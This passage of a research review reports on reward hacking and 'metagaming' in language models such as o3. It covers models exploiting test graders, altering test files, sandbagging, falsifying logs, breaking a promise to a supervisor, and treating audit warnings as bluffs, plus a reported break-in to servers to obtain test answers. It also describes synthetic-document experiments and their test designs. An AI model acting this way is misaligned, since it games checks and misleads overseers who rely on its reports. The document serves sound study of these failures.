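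The model's scores passed a fixed threshold at about step 27 for judging correctness, step 47 for predicting the tests and step 103 for explaining loopholes. Exploits appeared in a quarter of its own answers only at about step 164. The scores also helped forecast hacking. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high scores hacked in 37% of their answers 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. Removing the internal directions linked to the three abilities reduced hacking by 26 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on ordinary coding only from 61% to 59%.

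This is good evidence that understanding the tests helps a model exploit them. It is weaker evidence for the loop, because the questions measured what the model could say when asked, not how often it thought about the tests unprompted. The model also began exploiting the tests before it fully understood them. In one example from step 40, it returned the object that equals anything and believed this was a valid solution. By step 140, it wrote that the object did not solve the problem but would pass. Reward for a poorly understood exploit may therefore have helped the model understand the tests, as gradual assembly predicts, but ordinary practice with the tests could have done so too.

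The model could also still recognise the exploits after it had mostly stopped using them. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training it under different rewards. When they blocked all three exploits, its ability to recognise them hardly changed. When they rewarded only correct solutions, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the ability again remained. After they restored the exploits, hacking returned to a quarter of answers within 22 steps. If attention to the grader persists in the same way, patching known exploits may not slow a model's search for new ones.

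OpenAI's later training of o3, which included safety training, had mixed effects on metagaming:

| Test | Metagaming late in capabilities training | Metagaming in the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

Misaligned actions in Log Falsification also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its metagaming. In ordinary use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding tool Codex and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

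### What data would show the loop directly

To observe the loop, researchers would need a record of each attempt that shows whether the model thought about the grader, whether it then found a new exploit, and what reward it received. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected something close to this in *SimHack*. They logged every step of 325 training runs on coding problems, more than 19.3 million attempts, and classified each attempt as correct, hacking or other.

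They found that the rate of hacking before training did not determine when hacking would take over. Hacking took over sooner when the model made more attempts per problem, as we would expect if the model has to find rare exploits by sampling. If one attempt in 500 finds an exploit, a group of 16 attempts includes at least one exploit about 3% of the time, and a group of 64 about 12%.

Dividing each of the three categories by whether the model had considered the grader would make it possible to test the loop. The classification should draw on internal activity as well as written reasoning, since almost a third of the loophole recognition that Beigi and colleagues found by questioning their model was missing from its reasoning. Researchers could then check three predictions:

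- **Attention leads to discovery.** At the same checkpoint and on the same task, attentive attempts should find new exploits more often. Raising or lowering attention artificially, much as Anthropic did when it steered Claude Fable 5, would show whether it is the cause.
- **Discovery leads to attention.** Attention should rise more after updates that reward a newly found exploit than after otherwise similar updates.
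- **Removing exploits slows the growth of attention.** Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with exploits available to only one from the start. If attention grew equally fast in both, something other than exploits would be driving it.

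## How can one reward-seeking drive be told from a bundle of habits?

A model that hacks its tests and thinks about its grader may have a single drive to satisfy graders, or several habits that were each rewarded in training. We can't tell which from its training scores, because two models that give the same answers to the training tasks with the same probabilities earn the same rewards on average, even if they work differently inside.

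The usual way to expose a wrong goal is to change the tasks. Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin reveals the mistake, and training with the coin in different places can correct it. Højmark and colleagues argue that this remedy may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly works out what the new tasks reward will keep scoring well. A model with a bundle of habits may score badly at first, but further training can give it new habits that score well. The two kinds of model differ most after the scoring has changed but before any update has rewarded a different behaviour.

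### What each hypothesis predicts

| Change | One reward-seeking drive | A bundle of habits |
|---|---|---|
| The model comes to believe that its grader rewards something else | Behaviour shifts towards the new preference, even on matters that no earlier exploit involved | Behaviour stays much the same |
| The model meets a new kind of grader | The model works out what the grader checks and adapts within a few attempts | Old habits appear if the surface cues are familiar |
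| A habit stops paying | The model drops the habit once it learns this, before any further training | The habit continues until updates weaken it |
| Researchers disable one shared component | All the exploits become less common together | One or two exploits become less common |

Any of these tests can mislead. A model with a drive may keep a habit that is no longer rewarded because it doesn't believe that the scoring has changed. If a new grader happens to resemble an old one, a model with separate habits may seem to adapt to it. Disabling a shared component could weaken several habits that share only a skill, such as reading test files. It could also damage the model in general, so researchers would have to check that it can still do honest work. Højmark and colleagues note that in Anthropic's experiments with Claude Fable 5, steering against the representation of the grader changed behaviour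 and lowered training reward. Some of the rewarded behaviour therefore depended on that representation, but several separate habits could all have been using it.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists faced the same problem with rats. A rat trained with food to press a lever may press because it expects food, or because past rewards have made the sight of the lever trigger the movement. It presses just as often during training in either case.

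Adams and Dickinson (1981) distinguished reward-seeking from habit by making rats value a food less. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made the rats ill after eating one kind, so that the rats developed an aversion to it. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but without getting any food, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

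Withholding the food was essential because, if the lever had still delivered pellets, a rat acting from habit could have learned from the unpleasant result to stop pressing. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone couldn't explain why one pressed less than the other.

Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much more practice than others kept pressing a lever for food they had come to avoid. Practice had turned a goal-directed action into a habit, the reverse of the change that gradual assembly proposes. More training therefore doesn't necessarily make behaviour more goal-directed, so researchers have to test a language model at several stages of its training.

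A rat can also fail to adjust for a reason other than habit. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which rats had to drink sugar water while thirsty before they acted as if it was especially satisfying in that state. Rats in another experiment needed no such experience. They had learned that a stick appeared along with a spray of salt water, and when an injection made them feel severely short of salt, they went straight to the stick and gnawed it. So an animal whose behaviour doesn't change may be acting from habit, or it may have a goal but not yet have connected the change to the action, and tests on language models have the same ambiguity.

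### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To run a similar test on a language model, researchers have to change its beliefs about the grader without rewarding any new behaviour. They could state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may suspect a trick. In one transcript reproduced by Højmark and colleagues, a model had to choose between users and the grader, and it chose users, reasoning that graders would reward this. A model that cared about users would have given the same answer.

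Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader's wishes in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. These covered three choices of coding style with no correct answer: whether to build a Python list with an explicit loop or a one-line list comprehension, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail at once.

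Using only documents about the grader would give misleading results. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues add that the documents might make the model write more comprehensions simply by mentioning them.

The problem turned up in an early experiment. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents about a fictional European Union law that required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. The model's style shifted about as much whichever authority the documents described, so the shift didn't reveal whom the model was trying to please.

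The solution was to set two authorities against each other:

1. The researchers describe two fictional worlds. In one, the grader prefers a feature f, such as comprehensions, and another authority D prefers the alternative, written ¬f. In the other world, the preferences are reversed. D can be users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law.
2. A language model expands each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. They describe what the authority wants and never how AI models respond, so that a model can't simply imitate the behaviour.
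3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the tested model on each world, with equal amounts of text about the two authorities.
4. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses f.

The result is the log-odds gap,

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − logit R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where G is the grader, R is the rate at which a copy uses f after learning the preferences in brackets, and logit r = ln(r / (1 − r)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and zero means that swapping the preferences makes no difference. If the copies write comprehensions 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 2.2. An old habit of writing comprehensions, or a general tendency to think of them after reading about them, would raise both logits and largely cancel out.

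Log-odds matter when a model already uses a feature nearly all the time. Rises from 90% to 99% and from 50% to 59% are both nine percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by about 1.4. Because log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, the researchers estimate each rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k of n answers used the feature.

This procedure changes what the model thinks will earn the reward, whereas the rat experiment changed the reward's value. To copy devaluation more closely, experimenters could convince the model that nobody will use the score. A model that sought the score only to avoid modification should then stop seeking it, while a rote habit should continue.

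### Models with planted aims

Højmark and colleagues checked the method by applying it to models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, each to please a different authority. For each version, they told the model to act for that authority in tasks where documents expressed conflicting wishes. They kept the attempts in which it did so, had it rewrite its reasoning to present pleasing the authority as its own aim, and fine-tuned it on the results.

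On short Python tasks, the method identified the planted aim in all three versions. When the grader's and users' preferences conflicted, the version trained to please the grader shifted 81 percentage points towards the grader's.

The version trained to please users did less well, leaning slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks when users and the grader conflicted. The researchers blame the version and not the method, because gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before this training and other checks showed that this version had learned the users' aim least well. It had still moved towards users compared with the original model. The researchers' explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the result. It also means that a gap from one model is hard to interpret alone, and that a change between two versions of the same model is better evidence.

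The researchers also acknowledge that a small amount of fine-tuning probably produces surface patterns more than deep preferences. A method that detects planted aims might still miss or misread a disposition that developed over a long reinforcement learning run.

### How the gap changed during o3's training

The main experiment covered four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, all from before safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers compared all six pairs of authorities on all three style choices, in both directions, which took 36 fine-tuned copies. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

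Averaged over those tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more obedient to whatever authority it read about.

The later checkpoints might still have remembered the documents better. The flat results for the other pairs don't rule this out, because better memory would magnify an existing preference, and those pairs showed little preference. Højmark and colleagues considered this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately accounted for the increase.

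The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and sometimes absent on a set of longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma. The researchers don't know why. These latter tasks may elicit less reward-seeking, or the model may recall the documents less often while doing them. In that case, like the thirsty rats, the model could have the goal without using the new information.

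The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one world, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while leadership demanded finishing the task at any cost. In the test, the model needed a certain editing tool to finish the task, but it could get the access it needed only by promising a supervisor that it would never use that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

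| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The gaps in the last column can be calculated from the percentages. Changing the model's belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early and about 68 late in training. The Log Falsification test showed the same pattern.

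After reading documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as before. Documents saying that the grader rewards honesty made a large difference. This suggests that the checkpoint normally behaved as if finishing the task was what counted, but not out of fixed habit. These results are harder to interpret than those for coding style, because the documents described situations similar to the test and may have made honesty more prominent in general. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents substantially reduced promise-breaking.

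All of this evidence comes from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short, fairly simple programming tasks. It agrees with the growth in metagaming that OpenAI found in o3, but o3 belongs to the same family.

### Models trained to hack their tests

A model with only a bundle of hacking habits should not shift its code towards a grader's preference between list comprehensions and loops. Højmark and colleagues tested this on two models that had learned to alter test files when Redwood Research trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The table gives the average shift towards the grader's preference on short Python tasks, in percentage points.

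| Model | Before training to hack | After training to hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The synthetic documents never mentioned altering tests, and writing a comprehension uses none of the same techniques. The researchers infer that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader, not just a set of narrow exploits. Before the measurement, Redwood Research had also observed that gpt-oss-120b developed a stronger tendency to hack and reasoned more openly about reward.

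The inference is sound, because a model whose only relevant habit was overwriting test files would not have changed its coding style. But the result doesn't show that the broad tendency produced the hacking. A model could overwrite tests by rote and also have become more attentive to graders, perhaps because training rewarded both. To test whether the broad tendency produced the hacking, researchers could use documents to teach a hacking model that its grader now detects altered tests and gives them no credit. The model should then stop if a broad drive was behind the hacking, and continue if it was a rote habit.

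The two models also differ greatly. Kimi K2.5's 15-point shift is consistent with a weak drive alongside strong habits. On the promise task, its gaps were smaller than the original model's or negative, with wide margins of error. Some of the difference may be because the documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership, while Kimi is another company's model.

Each rate in the study came from a single fine-tuned copy. To gauge the effect of chance, the researchers repeated one fine-tuning five times on a smaller model, with different samples of documents, and the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. The samples shared more than four-fifths of their documents, so rates from fully independent samples would probably vary more. Even so, an increase of 53 points is far larger than this kind of noise.

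A negative result would be harder to interpret. The researchers had to revise the documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If it found no gap in an unfamiliar model, they couldn't tell whether the model lacked a drive or the documents had failed to change its beliefs. More capable models might also recognise an implanted belief and hide how they would otherwise act on it.

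### Reflexes and pursuit

The blogger nostalgebraist defended a more divided picture of reward-seeking in his 2026 essay questioning the idea of metagaming. He wrote it after reports that an OpenAI model had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. He distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes", which stay the same whatever the model learns about its situation, from "flexible reward-pursuit", which adapts to new information.

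His example of a reflex is the mannered style of Claude Fable 5, which he suspects came from an automatic judge that gave high scores too easily. The model can explain accurately why a verbal trick doesn't work on a particular user, then use the trick again. A model that used it to please the user would stop. He imagines a similar hacking reflex in a model whose training environments all had the same security flaw. The model still runs the command that exploited the flaw, although the command now does nothing. Breaking into a real company's servers can't be a reflex of this kind, because the model has to respond to each obstacle.

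Nostalgebraist argues that one model can have both a reward-seeking drive and a bundle of habits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that METR could not give it a meaningful score. Yet he used it almost daily for programming and could not recall seeing it cheat. He reasoned that if it pursued reward everywhere, it would waste his time looking for answer keys that don't exist. He proposed that models pursue reward flexibly in situations that look like graded exercises, and that the bad effects of training that appear in ordinary use are almost all reflexes.

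He also reported that when he gave Claude models a score to maximise, they found solutions that raised the score but missed the point. When he instead showed them the same scoring criteria as a description of what he wanted, without any score, the solutions were much better. He noted that he had not studied this systematically.

Bronson Schoen, a co-author of both the metagaming study and the contrastive-belief study, objected that the thesis was empirically wrong and that evidence against it was accumulating across models. He thought the essay relied too heavily on one person's experience, since other users regularly see models hack in everyday coding. He also questioned the essay's claim that Sol's skill at software design had spread from training on tasks with checkable answers, because developers probably grade design directly, using rubrics that models write. He cited the contrastive-belief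 experiments as evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader will reward.

In reply, nostalgebraist said that he was already convinced of that last point and had cited the study in his essay. He also accepted that models might often hack in everyday coding, but claimed that such behaviour depends on the context and appears in only part of ordinary use. Schoen found this claim reasonable but much weaker than the impression the essay gave.

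By the end of the exchange, they agreed that models sometimes pursue reward flexibly and that context affects how much, but they still disagreed about how much of the misbehaviour in ordinary use is reflexive. Personal experience can't settle this, because a user who sees a model cut a corner usually doesn't know what it would have done if it had believed something different about its grader. The persistent verbal tricks are better evidence, since the user has changed the model's information and seen no change in behaviour. But they are evidence only about style, and a model that learned its style as a reflex may have learned to handle tests differently.

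A commenter questioned whether the distinction is stable. They suggested that slightly more varied training would probably make a reflex a little more sophisticated, so that it responded to more of what the model knows about its surroundings. The reflex could use facts the model had already worked out for other purposes, even if the model never reasoned about the reflex itself. The commenter compared this to a toad's brain, which is also built from simple reflexes.

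This is close to gradual assembly. Suppose the coding model starts with a reflex to copy any value that follows the word "expected". Varied training could make the reflex depend on whether the file is a test, then on whether that test counts towards the score, and eventually on any evidence of how the grader works. At each stage the model would respond to a wider range of facts about the grader, and no single stage would mark the change from reflex to pursuing reward. The log-odds gap suits this possibility because it is a continuous measure.

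The same behaviour can also combine habit and goal pursuit. Someone with a habit of exercising may set out to exercise without deliberating, then find another way to do it if the gym is closed. Some psychologists call this a goal habit, because past reward has made the choice of goal automatic while the means remain flexible. Similarly, a model that detects signs of a test might adopt the goal of passing it without weighing alternatives, then pursue that goal with great ingenuity.

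### A toy environment

In the toy environment where the late o3 checkpoint decoded a hint about its reward, the model has to output a number. It can follow its instructions or a hint that an odd number will be rewarded. The researchers recorded how often an early checkpoint, a late checkpoint and the released model followed the hint.

The behaviour persisted when the researchers renamed the field containing the hint, whereas a narrow habit tied to the word "reward" should have disappeared. Rewording the instructions greatly changed how often the models followed the hint, but the late checkpoint still followed it more often than the early checkpoint or the released model did. The model also decoded the hint from an obscure programming language, which a fixed response could hardly have done.

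Other results look less like skilful reward-seeking. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt explicitly said that doing so would be misaligned. When the researchers warned that they would audit some of its answers, its behaviour changed somewhat with the stated chance of an audit, but it sometimes followed the hint even when an audit was almost certain. A model that sought approval and believed the warning should have stopped. But the checkpoint sometimes dismissed the threat of review as a bluff, so a mistaken belief, rather than a fixed habit, may explain why it kept following the hint.

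The environment's prompt includes the grader's preference, a weakness the contrastive method was designed to avoid. The researchers say the environment shows which interpretation of an odd situation the model leans towards, and that nobody can assume the model takes the stated reward at face value. The results are good evidence that this leaning grew stronger during training, but weaker evidence about what the model wanted.

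### A drive that depends on the context

A model might have a real reward-seeking drive that is active only in some contexts. Shard theory would allow this, and so does the definition of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues use.

In *RL creates split personas* (2026), Jan Betley explains how a model could come to hack in one setting while behaving well in most others. When training rewards hacking in one environment, it makes hacking more likely both in general and in situations like that one. Training in other environments reduces the general tendency but has less effect on the specific one. Suppose each update in a hackable environment adds one unit to both tendencies, and each update elsewhere subtracts one unit from the general tendency. After 100 updates of each kind, the general tendency is back at zero and the specific one is at 100.

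Betley contrasts this with a single character that tries to please every grader. He notes that training can teach a model to give one-word answers whenever the word "banana" appears, and he doubts that the model imagines a grader who wants this. He isn't sure which account is better, and he concedes that split personas don't easily explain why models mention graders more as training goes on. He speculates that models may come to mention the grader as a convenient excuse for doing whatever earns reward.

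Anthropic has produced what looks like a single reward-seeking drive. A commenter on *RL creates split personas* says the company trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a broad range of real reward hacks. The model took actions it believed would earn a high reward, including harmful and deceptive ones. It appeared aligned when nothing suggested reward or grading.

But good behaviour in ordinary use doesn't prove that the drive is absent there. Meinke points out that a reward-seeking model could behave well in an unfamiliar setting by working out what a good reward model would reward. Researchers therefore need to measure the gap in each context, not just watch how the model behaves.

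Researchers could tell one reward-seeking drive from a bundle of habits by separately varying whether a task resembles the model's training and whether it contains signs of grading. The table shows the log-odds gap each hypothesis predicts.

| Task | Drive active everywhere | Drive triggered by signs of grading | Drive triggered by resemblance to training | Separate habits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
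| Resembles training, signs of grading | Large | Large | Large | Small |
| Resembles training, no signs of grading | Large | Small | Large | Small |
| Unfamiliar, signs of grading | Large | Large | Small | Small |
| Unfamiliar, no signs of grading | Large | Small | Small | Small |

Researchers could create an unfamiliar task with signs of grading by asking the model to arrange a delivery date by email and mentioning that someone will score the message. They could create a familiar task without those signs by presenting an ordinary programming problem as a user's request, with no tests or scores. The model's old exploits might still appear in familiar tasks under any of these hypotheses, so researchers should measure the gap on a feature unrelated to the exploits, such as coding or writing style.

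Other differences between the tasks could distort the comparison. A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay suggested that the important contrast might be between long, unsupervised runs and short ones with frequent guidance, since graded exercises tend to be long and unsupervised. Researchers would have to keep task length and supervision the same. They would also have to check that the model recalls the synthetic documents equally well in every setting, or they might mistake forgetting for the absence of a drive.

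The number of samples would be manageable. If a copy uses a feature about half the time, 300 answers give the logit of that rate a standard error of about 0.12. Each gap combines two such estimates, so comparing two gaps involves four and raises the standard error to about 0.23. A difference of 0.5 between contexts would then just stand out from sampling noise, though variation between fine-tuned copies would add more noise.

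Repeating the test at several checkpoints would provide direct evidence of how the drive developed. If training assembled it gradually, the gap might first appear in tasks like those where the habits formed, then spread to other graded tasks as the model learned to recognise what they have in common. If the model already had a complete reward-seeking policy and training only made it more common, the gap should grow in many graded tasks at about the same time. The o3 results can't distinguish these patterns, because the model may have recalled the documents better in some tasks than in others.
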